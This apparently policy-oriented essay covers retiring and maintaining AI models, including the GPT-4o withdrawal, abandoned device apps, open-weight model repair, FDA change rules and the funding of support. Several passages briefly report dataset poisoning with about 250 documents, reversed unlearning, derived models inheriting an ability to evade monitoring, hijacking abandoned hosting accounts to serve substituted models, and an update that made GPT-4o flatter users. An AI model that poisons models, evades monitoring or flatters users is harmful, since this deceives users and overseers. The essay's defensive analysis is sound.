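Tests of the model are better evidence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations in which a user was, for example, grieving, lonely or suicidal. The researchers ran each conversation five times with each model, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

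| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was small enough to be due to chance, but the other two differences probably weren't. The result the researchers consider most critical for safety came from a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o did better with a user who had panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for avoiding harmful advice, compared with GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

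Based on these results, replacing GPT-4o would protect some users and expose others to worse advice. But the study has serious weaknesses. The judge was a commercial product from one author's company, and nobody has yet checked its scores against human experts' scores. The 17-year-old's conversation ran only five times per model. And most people were using GPT-5.2, not GPT-5-mini, when GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February.

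OpenAI does not seem to have treated the removal as an emergency. When it announced the February removal, it cited low use and better replacements and did not mention danger. It also kept selling versions of GPT-4o through the API for another eleven months, and other companies could build companion apps on them. Since September 2025, OpenAI had also had a narrower safety measure in ChatGPT, which could pass sensitive conversations to another model regardless of which model the user had chosen. If this worked, it had already removed some of the danger that a full withdrawal was supposed to remove.

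Withdrawal can be a good safety measure for a hosted model because it reaches every user at once. It can also hurt people who relied on the model to cope. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), a study of the first 48 hours after GPT-4o's removal in August, warns that attached users may experience even a safety change as the loss of a companion. It recommends gradual changes, clear schedules and a short period when both the old and new models are available.

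Keeping an old model available for longer is sensible when the developer is retiring it to free up computers. It is much harder to defend if the model is failing to detect that teenagers are suicidal. A developer should therefore state why it is retiring a model. If the reason is safety, it can act quickly, direct users to human help and publish the test results behind its decision. Fifteen days is too short when the reason is capacity and users were promised ample notice.

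### What remains after a shutdown

An organisation can stop using a model and still live with its effects. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses that name for whatever an AI system leaves behind that continues to influence an organisation's decisions, skills or reputation. Frimpong distinguishes six types, which a hospital might recognise after withdrawing its triage tool:

| Type of debris | Example in the hospital |
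|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Patients distrust the hospital's next computer system |
| Accountability | Nobody is in charge of reviewing the tool's old mistakes |
| Capability | Nurses are out of practice at sorting patients themselves |
| Data | Patients' files still contain the tool's rankings |
| Procedural | The written routine still tells staff to wait for a ranking |
| Equity | Women whom the tool ranked too low still have heart damage |

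The loss of capability matters most on the day of the shutdown, because after three years with the tool, some nurses may never have used the written protocol they would have to fall back on. The data problem takes longer to appear. If the triage company trains its next model on the hospital's files, the new model could learn from the old one's rankings to underrate chest pain in women.

Frimpong's best-documented example comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a self-learning program from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The program treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

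This is strong evidence that harm can outlast a system, but most of the harm came from what officials did while the program was running. Switching the program off couldn't repay anyone, and keeping it on wouldn't have helped either. The families needed someone to find the wrong decisions, reverse them and pay.

The other example is much weaker. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a program to score job applicants, then abandoned it after finding that it marked down applications containing the word "women's". Frimpong suggests that the program may have influenced how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards, but acknowledges that this is an inference, since no independent account of the aftermath exists.

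### A protocol for withdrawing a system

Frimpong proposes a 13-step decommissioning protocol. The hospital would first record why it was withdrawing the triage tool and who had approved the decision. It would save the tool's rankings and logs, document what staff had actually used it for, and review its errors and near misses.

The hospital would then check whether the tool had distorted patients' records, whether any routines still relied on it, and whether nurses could manage without it. It would also check whether some groups of patients had fared worse than others or lost trust in the hospital.

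The remaining steps deal with the findings. Patients would get a way to challenge old decisions, and a named officer would take responsibility for any remaining risk. The hospital would correct its records, retrain staff, tell the public where appropriate, and keep the lessons for its next purchase.

Much of this is ordinary good management, and the first few steps would preserve evidence that an injured patient might need. The hospital has to do some of the work before the model is retired, because it can't run old cases through a hosted model afterwards. With 60 days' notice, it would have to review the old tool while preparing for the new one.

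Hospitals might never start the protocol, because it suits a system that an organisation abandons after a failure, and most retirements are routine. When the triage company replaces the model, the tool keeps its name, and nobody at the hospital thinks of this as withdrawing an AI system. But the old model's rankings stay in the files, so a hospital would need to carry out at least the steps on records and past errors whenever the model changes.

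Another difficulty, according to Frimpong, is that organisations following the protocol would be collecting evidence against themselves. A hospital that documents its mistakes may face more claims than one that quietly switches the tool off. Frimpong therefore expects few organisations to adopt the protocol voluntarily, and wants regulators or large buyers to require it. Organisations that report problems honestly would get some legal protection, as in aviation, but that protection would have to leave injured patients' claims intact.

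Nobody appears to have tried the protocol. Frimpong reports no trial, and neither the Dutch tax authority nor Amazon followed it. There is no evidence yet of what it costs, how long it takes or whether it finds errors organisations would otherwise miss. A health service could test it fairly cheaply by having a few hospitals follow it the next time a supplier changes a model, then comparing the number of past mistakes they find with the number found at other hospitals.

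## What happens when a model stays in use without support

When a developer abandons an open-weight model, its copies keep running. People who want responsibility to pass to users assume that a hospital, for example, can keep an old model safe with enough help, while people who want the developer to stay liable tend to assume that only the developer can repair it. There is little direct evidence about unsupported AI models, but people have used unsupported connected devices for years.

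### Apps that outlived their makers

Many household devices, such as smart plugs and door locks, work through a phone app. In *When Apps Outlive Vendors*, Kang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to these apps when nobody maintains them. From more than four million Android apps in a research archive, they used a language model to pick out 95,058 whose descriptions suggested that they controlled a device. About two-thirds of these, 61,500, counted as abandoned in March 2025. Google's app store no longer offered 54,886 of them, and the other 6,614 had gone two years without an update. People who have an app on their phones can keep using it after it leaves the store.

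The researchers turned each app back into readable code. They searched it for outdated components, for web addresses that had stopped working or changed owners, and for personal data that the app would send to such addresses. They then did the same for 500 popular apps that still received updates.

| What the researchers found | Abandoned apps | Maintained apps |
|---|---|---|
| Apps with a component that seems to have a known security flaw | 73.6% | 69.8% |
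| Apps with at least one dead web address | 100% | 88.8% |
| Apps with at least one address on a blocklist | 69.4% | 11.4% |
| Apps with outdated encryption | 8.4% | 17% |
| Data destinations that are dead, blocklisted or under new ownership | 40.8% | 0.4% |

The first row is less alarming than it looks. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 52.5% of the matches between a component and a published flaw were wrong, and maintained apps did nearly as badly as abandoned ones. Most of the blocklisted addresses belonged to advertisers, and only 5% of the abandoned apps contained an address classed as malicious. In another sample, about a third of the apps didn't control a device.

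The largest difference is in the last row, which counts destinations, not apps. Kang and colleagues found that 1,444 abandoned apps, or 2.3%, sent data to a risky address. The 40.8% is also rough, since the paper's separate counts for removed and unupdated apps add up to about 49%. Even so, both figures are far above 0.4%. The popularity of the maintained apps doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the 1,000 most popular abandoned apps did slightly worse than the rest.

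A dead address is dangerous because anyone can buy a domain name that its owner has let lapse. The researchers describe how this could work with one smart-home app, which had more than 5,000 installations and was last updated in April 2020. An attacker would read the app's code to find the addresses it sends data to, register the domain when it expired, and set up a server that replied as the old one had. Without the user noticing, the app would then send the attacker data on whether the front door was locked and when the lights went off.

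This scenario is hypothetical, since the study measured weaknesses, not attacks or victims. Abandonment also doesn't cause every flaw. One component of the same app had a serious weakness for which a fix had existed since July 2019, but the maker left the fix out of its final update nine months later. Because the maker then abandoned the app, the weakness became permanent.

### Support periods that buyers can't find

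Owners may not know that support has ended. The US Federal Trade Commission surveyed 184 connected products for *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024). Staff spent up to three minutes looking for each product's support period on its web page and up to three more searching Google. Most of the pages didn't give a support period, and staff couldn't find one through Google for 124 of the products.

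Some of the answers they did find were wrong or contradictory. One maker promised "lifetime" support on the product's page, but its support pages showed that security updates had stopped in 2021. For another product, Google's AI summary gave a support period of three to six months, which was actually the battery life.

The FTC staff thought that a company might be breaking the law if it suggested how long a product would work but didn't disclose when updates would end. Since then, most of the response has come from state legislators. The California and New York bills described earlier stalled this year. The New York State Senate's *Connected consumer product end of life disclosure act* would have made companies give a specific date for the end of support. That would have helped, because FTC staff also had trouble finding release dates, and "three years from release" is of little use without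 one. The bill filed with the Massachusetts Legislature would make companies put the end date on the packaging.

### How people repair a model

The smart-home app needed an ordinary software patch that it never received. Programmers had found the faulty code in one component and published a corrected version. The app's maker only had to swap it in, and could then have checked that the attack no longer worked.

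Engineers can seldom trace a model's fault to a specific part, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusted together. Suppose a hospital uses an abandoned open-weight model to summarise discharge letters, and staff notice that it sometimes leaves out an instruction to stop taking a drug. The hospital would have to reduce the fault by training the model further, adding a filter around it or restricting its use.

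To train the model further, the hospital would collect letters that the model had summarised badly, write correct summaries and adjust the weights until the model produced something close to them. The extra training can spoil answers that were fine before. For example, the model might begin telling patients to stop drugs that their doctor wanted them to continue. The training can also change how the model behaves on very different tasks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an expert review of safeguards, describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics.

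A filter doesn't change the model's weights. It could be a small program that lists every drug in the letter and holds back any summary that omits one. The hospital could test the filter quite easily and remove it if it caused trouble. But it would miss misspelled names, and it would pass a summary that named a drug without mentioning that the patient should stop taking it. If it held back too many good summaries, staff would get used to clicking past the warning.

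The hospital could also stop using the model for patients whose medicines had changed. This needs no engineering, but somebody has to make sure staff follow the rule. The hospital would also lose much of the model's benefit, since many patients leave with a new prescription.

Developers often combine such measures so that one catches what another misses. This works better against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past models' safeguards about half the time.

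Whichever method the hospital chooses, it needs to test the result, and rare faults take a lot of testing to detect. If staff check 600 new summaries and find no missing instructions, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of missing instructions still extends to about 0.6%, or one summary in 160. They would also need to check that the rest of each summary was no worse than before.

These measures can't fix every fault. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that it is difficult to remove something a model has already learned. Developers can filter bad material out of the data before training, but they may discover only after a long training run that the filter failed, and then have to start again.

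### What users can repair without the developer

A user's options depend on what the developer has released.

| Task | Hosted model | Weights alone | Weights, training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the same version | Until the developer retires it | Yes | Yes |
| Add a filter or restrict use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train the model further | Only if the developer offers this | Yes, if the licence allows | Yes, if the licence allows |
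| Look for the cause in the training data | No | No | Yes |
| Train the model again without the bad data | No | No | In principle |

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of each type of model release. Claude 4 and GPT-5 are hosted models, and customers could also fine-tune GPT-5. Meta and DeepSeek published the weights of Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. BigScience, a research collaboration, released the weights, training data and code of its model BLOOM under a licence that restricts some uses.

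A customer of a hosted model can build a good filter, but it becomes useless when the developer retires the model. The hospital with the discharge letters has only the weights. It can correct letters that omit discontinued drugs, but it can't investigate why the model omits them. The training data may have included thousands of summaries by people who didn't bother to mention such drugs, but the hospital can't check. Getting the weights from escrow would leave it in the same position.

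Outsiders can do considerably more if they have the data and the code. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) trained a family of models from scratch on public datasets. They did most of the work on no more than a handful of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. They published the data, code and settings along with the weights, so another group that found a bad source could remove it and repeat the training.

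But these models only score documents so that a search engine can put the most relevant ones first. Leading general models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Bengio and colleagues. A hospital that had every file behind such a model still couldn't afford to train it again, but it could at least search the data for the cause of the fault, which would help it write better corrections.

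### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

In April 2025, when OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, it could replace the model for everyone who used it. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year. People and programs were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. If OpenAI had found a similar fault in that model, it could have replaced the files on the download page but not the copies already downloaded.

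A corrected version may never reach those copies. A set of weights is just a large file, and nothing alerts its owner when the developer publishes a better one. The hospital may have got its copy from a website other than the developer's. It may also be running a compressed version that a volunteer made to fit smaller machines, in which case somebody would have to compress the corrected weights before the hospital could use them.

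Some users will also refuse a correction they know about, often for good reasons. Kang and colleagues cite research which found that people who avoid automatic updates have often had a bad experience with one, and a study in which "update" was among the most frequent words in negative reviews of device apps. A hospital that has spent weeks testing one version of a model has more reason than most to keep using that version.

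A developer can't take a model's weights back after publishing them, so it has the most power to correct faults before then. Casper and colleagues therefore want more research on releasing models in stages. A developer might first offer the model only through its own computers, watch how people use it and publish the weights later. This would catch some faults early, but not those that appear years afterwards, for example when doctors start prescribing a new drug.

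### How faults pass into derived models

Correcting the original model also does little to fix the models others have built from it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that its users were increasingly adapting models instead of only downloading them.

Someone who adapts a model normally starts from its existing weights, so the new model keeps whatever the additional training doesn't change. If a company trains the discharge-letter model further on nursing-home records that don't involve stopping a drug, the fault will probably survive. Bengio and colleagues warn that products can inherit more serious flaws this way, such as a vulnerability to particular attacks or an ability to get around monitoring.

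The company's additional training was also fitted to the old weights. To benefit from a corrected version of the original model, the company would have to repeat that training on the new weights and test the result. If the company has also closed, nobody will do this.

Repairs can also be lost when people downstream modify a model. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that other researchers had reversed this with fewer than 100 training examples. Those researchers were trying to undo the repair, but fine-tuning for other purposes might also weaken one.

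Inherited faults are difficult to trace because many people, often in different countries, may have changed the model in turn. Casper and colleagues note that this also makes it harder to establish who is accountable and easier for one of these people to slip in something harmful. These problems are separate from the legal status of modifiers. Lin and colleagues propose a common machine-readable record of the data, code and weights behind each model. Someone who found a fault in one of Alibaba's Qwen models could then list every recorded model that descends from it. Hugging Face already keeps some of this information. The list would be useful, although someone would still have to test each model for the fault.

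### Abandoned accounts and what hosting sites can do

Old accounts on model-sharing sites may carry the same risk as lapsed domain names. Programs often fetch a model by its account name and model name, for instance when someone installs the program on a new computer. If a developer deletes its account and the site lets somebody else register the name, the new owner could upload a different model at the old address, and programs would fetch it without any change to their code. An intruder who guessed the password to a neglected account could do the same.

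The substitute might behave normally in almost every test. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when it receives particular prompts. A hospital that checked a hundred of its summaries would probably see nothing wrong.

Kang's team studied web domains, so its figures can't be used to estimate how often this happens with models. But users can protect themselves with little effort by keeping their own copy of the weights, or by making the program accept only a file with the right cryptographic fingerprint. With the fingerprint check, the program will also reject a genuine correction until somebody approves it, which is probably what a hospital wants.

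Hosting sites could remove much of the risk by never reassigning a deleted account's name. They could also label a model as unsupported when its developer announces the end of support or stops answering messages.

A site that hosts a model can take it down. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misuse, although determined people can still find copies elsewhere. They also suggest that sites use their terms of service to remove models that people have modified for harmful purposes. Removal is sensible for a model adapted to produce abusive images, but it is a poor response to an ordinary fault, because a hospital using the model would lose the page where it might have read a warning. The site could instead block new downloads and leave the page up with a notice explaining the fault. It could also write to the account holders who had downloaded the model, but that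 would miss anyone who had downloaded it without logging in.

### When somebody else takes over

Other people sometimes maintain products that their makers have abandoned. Volunteers in the LineageOS project supply newer versions of Android for phones that no longer get updates, and some security companies sell fixes for old versions of Windows. LineageOS can do this because Google publishes most of Android's source code. The volunteers generally can't repair the closed software that chip makers supply for parts such as the modem, so a phone with a new operating system can still have an old flaw in that software. Someone maintaining a model with open weights but no training data faces a similar limit.

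Open weights still benefit users because, as Gomes argues, people can run and adapt such a model without depending on a central provider. The hospital can keep its summariser until it has found and tested a better one, even if that takes two years. It also keeps patients' letters on its own computers.

Running the old model should get cheaper too. Gomes cites an estimate that AI hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. At that rate, the computers needed for the same model would cost about a third as much after three years (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The cost of matching GPT-3.5's performance fell far faster, by a factor of more than 280 in under two years, according to another figure Gomes cites. Cheaper hardware can explain only a small part of that drop. Much of the rest presumably came from newer, more efficient models, which is a reason to replace an old model.

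Users of the same open-weight model can also share the work. Bengio and colleagues point out that when more people can examine a model, someone is more likely, though not certain, to find its faults. If forty hospitals use the same summariser, one could write the filter for drug names and the others could test it on their own letters. A company might sell all of them a maintained version.

For a fault like the missing drug instructions, this could well be enough, because staff can see the mistake by comparing the summary with the letter. It would work less well for a triage model that underrates chest pain in women, because each ranking may look reasonable on its own and the hospitals would have to follow up many patients to discover the pattern. They could then add a rule for chest pain, but they might not know which other complaints the model underrates.

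Shared maintenance also depends on having enough users. A widely used model may attract volunteers or a company to maintain it, but a model used only in one factory's cameras probably won't. The new maintainer can also lose interest or run out of money, so the hospitals should ask it for an end-of-support date before they rely on it.

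## How long support should last for safety-relevant systems, and who would pay

A hospital that asks for an end-of-support date also needs to know whether the date is late enough. Developers shouldn't have the only say over support periods for safety-relevant systems. The company that sells a triage tool needs months to test a replacement model, and the hospital expects to use the tool for years, but the model's developer suffers little of the harm if the model disappears too soon. For a recipe assistant, the developer can reasonably choose the date alone, because nobody gets hurt if the assistant stops working. The right support period depends mostly on how long the product lasts and how quickly its maker can change the model inside it.

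### How long models and machines last

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates the lifetimes of 141 versions of text models from developers' published schedules. The median lifetime was 16 months from release, adjusted for versions still in service. The medians were 18 months at OpenAI, 16 at Anthropic, 11 at Mistral and 10 at Google. Microsoft's cloud service normally retires a model 18 months after launch.

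Machines last much longer:

| Product | Typical life | Number of 16-month model lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Business software | 3 to 5 years | 2 to 4 |
| Server | 5 to 6 years | about 4 |
| Hospital scanner or infusion pump | about 10 years | 7 or 8 |
| Car | about 15 years | about 11 |
| Factory machine | about 20 years | 15 |

The first two rows give accounting lives that Zhang and colleagues cite. The other three give rough figures, and individual machines vary widely.

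Some of these products, such as cars, can avoid the problem by carrying their models on board, so their owners mainly need repairs. The mismatch is worst for a long-lived machine that sends requests to a hosted model.

Developers can fairly reply that they already keep models for longer than most customers want them. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can easily switch between developers' models, a leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period. By the time the developer gives final notice, typically 11 months after release, the share has fallen to 2.5% of its peak. The model's dollar revenue falls less because the whole market is growing.

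But OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, and Zhang and colleagues expect businesses that have validated a model to switch more slowly. The triage company would probably be among a model's last customers, so it would still need the model when the developer was earning the least from it.

### When a new model needs the FDA's permission

In the United States, replacing the model in a medical device can also require permission from the FDA. Most devices that need this permission get it through "510(k) clearance", in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The rule for later changes, quoted in the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), requires a new clearance if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to its intended use.

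The maker itself assesses whether a change needs a new clearance. A change intended to improve safety or effectiveness significantly probably does. For other changes, the maker must still look for new risks, including unintended ones. Even if it decides that a change doesn't need clearance, it has to approve and document the change, and FDA inspectors can ask for the records.

The triage company is replacing the model only because the developer retired the old one. But the new model could rank any patient differently, so the company would find it hard to argue that the change was minor.

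Device clearance took about 156 days on average in the first half of 2026, according to MedTech Dive (2026). Riskier devices need premarket approval, which took nearly 599 days on average, though a few very slow cases raised that figure. A change to an approved device goes through a supplement, which may be quicker, but a 599-day application would outlast a model with an 18-month life.

### Changes approved in advance

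The FDA can also approve some changes before the maker needs them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a maker can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The FDA's 2025 reissue keeps the same three parts:

- a description of each change the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing it, with pass marks set in advance;
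- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

A maker that follows its approved plan can make the change without applying again. If the new version misses a pass mark, or the maker significantly departs from the plan in another way, the maker will probably need a new clearance. Selling the altered device without one would generally be illegal.

These plans suit a maker that retrains its own model. The FDA says changes that may qualify include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and moving to updated cloud infrastructure. It recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes that the maker can test.

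The triage company could probably write a plan for moving the same model to another cloud host, but it would struggle to describe a successor that the developer hasn't built yet. It could set a test in advance, such as requiring any replacement to rank 5,000 old cases at least as safely as the original, both overall and for women with chest pain. The FDA would then have to approve the test without knowing which model it would be used on. The law firm Hall Render describes the same difficulty in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), noting that makers can't fully specify updates to a general-purpose model in advance.

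#### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA raised the problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. The agency is considering controls for changed models that range from a record in the device maker's own files to FDA permission before each change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also asked how device makers should detect changes made by a model's developer. The consultancy Innolitics had earlier suggested to the FDA that a fixed set of tests be run every night. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says this is a way to catch a cloud company that changes a model without notice.

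One of the FDA's ideas could make revalidation faster. The tests a device passed before approval would become a baseline, and the maker would repeat them after each change instead of designing new ones. The paper also describes "shadow deployment", in which a device runs during real work without affecting patients' care. A triage company could use this to compare the old and new models on the same patients, but it would have to finish before the developer retired the old one.

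The FDA also suggested that developers could voluntarily give it a confidential file on each model, which device makers could refer to in their own applications. The file might include the model's known limitations and the developer's commitments about updates. A guaranteed minimum life for the model would be a valuable addition. But Hall Render stresses that the device maker would remain responsible for the finished product. Innolitics quotes the FDA as acknowledging that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

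Comments on the FDA's discussion paper closed on 19 October 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could still be months or years away. The FDA also has very little experience with these devices. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared one narrow function based on a language model in December 2025, while MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both could be right if the cleared product isn't yet on sale.

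### Six replacements in ten years

A simple example shows how much the support period and the notice period matter. Suppose a hospital uses the triage tool for ten years, under these assumptions:

- the tool starts with a newly released model;
- the developer retires the current model every 18 months and gives 60 days' notice;
- a suitable replacement is already available when the notice arrives;
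- the triage company starts work that day and needs 120 days to revalidate the tool.

The retirements fall in months 18, 36, 54, 72, 90 and 108, so the company has to replace the model six times. Each time, the old model disappears 60 days before the company has validated the new one. Over ten years, that makes 6 × 60 = 360 days without a validated model. On those days, the nurses must either rely on a model that nobody has finished testing or sort patients without the tool.

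The table compares this with longer notice and longer support. The last column assumes the company also needs FDA clearance and waits the average 156 days for it after revalidating the tool.

| Support and notice | Replacements | Days without a validated model | Days without a validated and cleared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months, 60 days' notice | 6 | 360 | 1,296 |
| 18 months, one year's notice | 6 | 0 | 0 |
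| Five years, 60 days' notice | 1 | 60 | 216 |
| Five years, one year's notice | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a year's notice, the company avoids the gap but still has to revalidate the tool six times, which takes 720 days of work in total. Five years of support cuts that work to 120 days, but the company still faces one gap if it gets only 60 days' notice.

The five-year result is slightly favorable because two five-year periods fit exactly into ten years. If the company spent the model's first year building the tool and getting it cleared, the retirements would fall in the tool's fourth and ninth years, and the tool would need two replacements. If models lasted the median 16 months instead of 18, the tool would need seven replacements, even without that first-year delay.

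The 120-day figure is also an assumption. A company with a good set of automated tests might need a month, while one that has to run a new clinical study could need more than a year.

Developers might point out that a careful company could avoid the gap even under today's policies by starting to test 60 days before the notice, but the company would need to know when to start. Anthropic lists a tentative date for each current model, about a year after release, before which it won't retire the model. It doesn't fix the actual date until it deprecates the model. Microsoft's 18-month rule is more helpful because the triage company could plan from the first day to start testing in month 14.

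A predictable date would therefore provide much of the benefit of long notice, but it wouldn't make companies act. Many of the programmers in Kim's study moved late even with months of warning, so regulators would need to check that the makers of safety-relevant products had started moving.

### The cost of keeping more models

A developer can estimate how many models it would have to keep in service with one multiplication:

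models in service = releases per year × years of support

A developer that releases four models a year must keep 4 × 1.5 = 6 in service to support each for 18 months, or 4 × 5 = 20 to support each for five years. This formula fits Anthropic's record quite well. Its model list includes seven with 2025 dates. At seven releases a year and 16 months of support each, about nine should be in service, and in early 2026 Anthropic had nine that it hadn't yet retired. If it supported each model for five years, it would have 35.

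Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. If so, going from six models to 20 would more than triple that cost. The developer's total bill would grow by a smaller proportion, because answering a request takes computation whichever model does it.

A developer could limit five-year support to some of its models. The makers of Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, support most releases for only nine months but provide at least five years of updates for one release every two years. An AI developer with four releases a year could support one of them for five years and the other three for 1.5 years each. It would then serve 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 5 = 9.5 models on average, instead of 20. Makers of safety-relevant products would build on the long-term model, and everyone else could switch to newer models sooner.

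Longer notice could be cheaper still. A year's notice adds no hosting costs if the developer can decide by month 6 to retire a model in month 18. If it waits until month 16 to decide, as it does with 60 days' notice, it has to run each model until month 28 and would serve about nine models at a time.

### Storage, hosting and repair

These estimates are for hosting, which is usually much more expensive than storage. At two bytes each, the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap, ordinary hard drive. Protecting the drive from theft probably costs more than buying it. Low storage costs help explain why Anthropic can afford to keep the weights of models it retires.

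To answer requests promptly, the same model has to sit in the memory of running AI chips. A common type of server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 in total, so the uncompressed model needs two servers. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, which is only an assumption, the 16 chips cost:

16 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $280,000 a year

The developer pays the same amount to keep a model running whether it answers ten requests or a million. A hospital service would also need spare machines in case one failed, and engineers to maintain them.

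Repair mostly takes people's time, and a fix for one model may not work on another. The cost depends on how many faults are found, so it could be nothing one year and a lot the next. Repairs can also create work for customers. If the developer retrains a model to fix one fault, the triage company may have to revalidate its tool even though the model's name hasn't changed.

A support law should therefore specify which kinds of support it requires. An investigator may need only the stored weights, while a factory with a model in its cameras needs repairs to that model. The triage company needs hosting and occasionally repairs.

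### Who could pay

At $50,000 a year, the triage company's fees would cover less than a fifth of the hosting in this example.

The developer could charge all its customers slightly more. At the same assumed price, a minimal installation for each of the 14 additional models would cost about $4 million a year. A large developer could probably spread even ten times that over its customers without losing many of them, but a small one might not be able to. The recipe company would object, as before. A more serious weakness is that the developer would spend the money as it came in each month, so if it became insolvent, there would be none left to run the old models.

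Under long-term contracts, the customers who need the models would pay for support. If ten companies like the triage company shared the $280,000, each would pay an extra $28,000 a year, which seems bearable. With only two customers, each would pay $140,000. This is another reason to concentrate safety-relevant products on a few long-term models. The developer's insolvency is again a problem, because an administrator can often abandon a contract that loses money, and customers who paid in advance may have to wait with the other creditors for repayment. A contract with a cloud host that has its own copy of the weights is safer, provided that the host's licence remains valid after the developer fails.

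Integrators could instead pay to run an open-weight model themselves. This fits the FDA's position that the device maker is responsible for the finished product, and the tool would keep working if the model's developer failed. A small model that does only triage might need one chip instead of 16. But an integrator with a dozen hospital customers may well be more likely to fail than the model's developer.

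Insurance is a poor way to pay for ordinary retirements. Insurers make money by covering events that probably won't happen to a particular customer, but a hosted model's retirement is almost certain, so the premium would have to equal the full cost of the replacement plus the insurer's expenses. Insurance is better suited to a developer's sudden insolvency. The policy could pay for urgent revalidation and extra nurses, although it couldn't bring the model back. The insurer would face claims from all the developer's customers at once, so it would probably limit its cover or require each customer to have a tested fallback.

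#### A fund set aside in advance

Nuclear power offers a better precedent for insolvency. American operators must show in advance that there will be money to dismantle a plant, and they commonly pay into a trust fund they don't control. An AI developer could do the same for each long-term model. If it promised five years of hosting but expected to lose interest after 18 months, the fund would need to cover the other three and a half years, which would cost about $1 million at $280,000 a year.

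A real service might cost ten times as much. That would still add only a few per cent to the cost of training a leading model, but it could be a heavy burden for a developer of small models.

The developer would have to pay into a support fund early. On OpenRouter, a typical model had earned 88% of its lifetime revenue by the time its developer gave final notice, so a levy that began then would collect very little. Even contributions from the first day wouldn't be enough if the developer failed in the second month. A regulator could ask for a bank guarantee until the fund was full.

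Of these arrangements, a separate fund would best survive the developer's insolvency, as long as creditors couldn't reach the money. A trustee with $1 million still couldn't run the model without its weights, so the fund would have to be paired with a copy held in escrow and a company ready to take over. If no safety-relevant customers remained, the trustee could return the money, whereas a nuclear plant has to be dismantled even if nobody wants its electricity.

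Long-term contracts seem the fairest choice for ordinary retirements, because the people who benefit from support pay for it and the developer learns how many such people there are. The fund would then be needed only for models with such contracts.

### Keeping short-lived models out of long-lived products

A regulator could also let developers choose any support period but forbid integrators from building short-lived models into long-lived safety-relevant products. The recipe company would pay nothing to support old models. Only developers that wanted hospitals' business would have to offer longer support.

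The strictest version would require a guarantee for the product's whole life, which is ten years for the triage tool. None of the developers' general retirement policies comes close to that. In practice, integrators would have to use models they could keep a copy of, which might be less accurate for some tasks. A triage model that misses more heart attacks every day could easily do more harm than a few 60-day gaps.

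It would be better to require the integrator to show that it can change models safely. In the example, revalidation and clearance together take 276 days, so the developer would have to guarantee at least that much notice. The integrator would also need a plan in case the developer suddenly failed, and the hospital would need nurses who still practised with the written protocol. An integrator with its own copy of the model wouldn't need guaranteed notice, since nobody else could switch the model off.

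If developers responded by forbidding medical use, some hospital staff might quietly use a general chatbot instead, which would be worse than a regulated tool with a short-lived model. A regulator could reduce this risk by starting with products whose failure can kill someone quickly, such as triage tools, and exempting programs that draft routine letters. The FDA, which already examines many such products before they go on sale, could begin by asking each applicant how much notice the model's developer has promised and how long a replacement would take to test.
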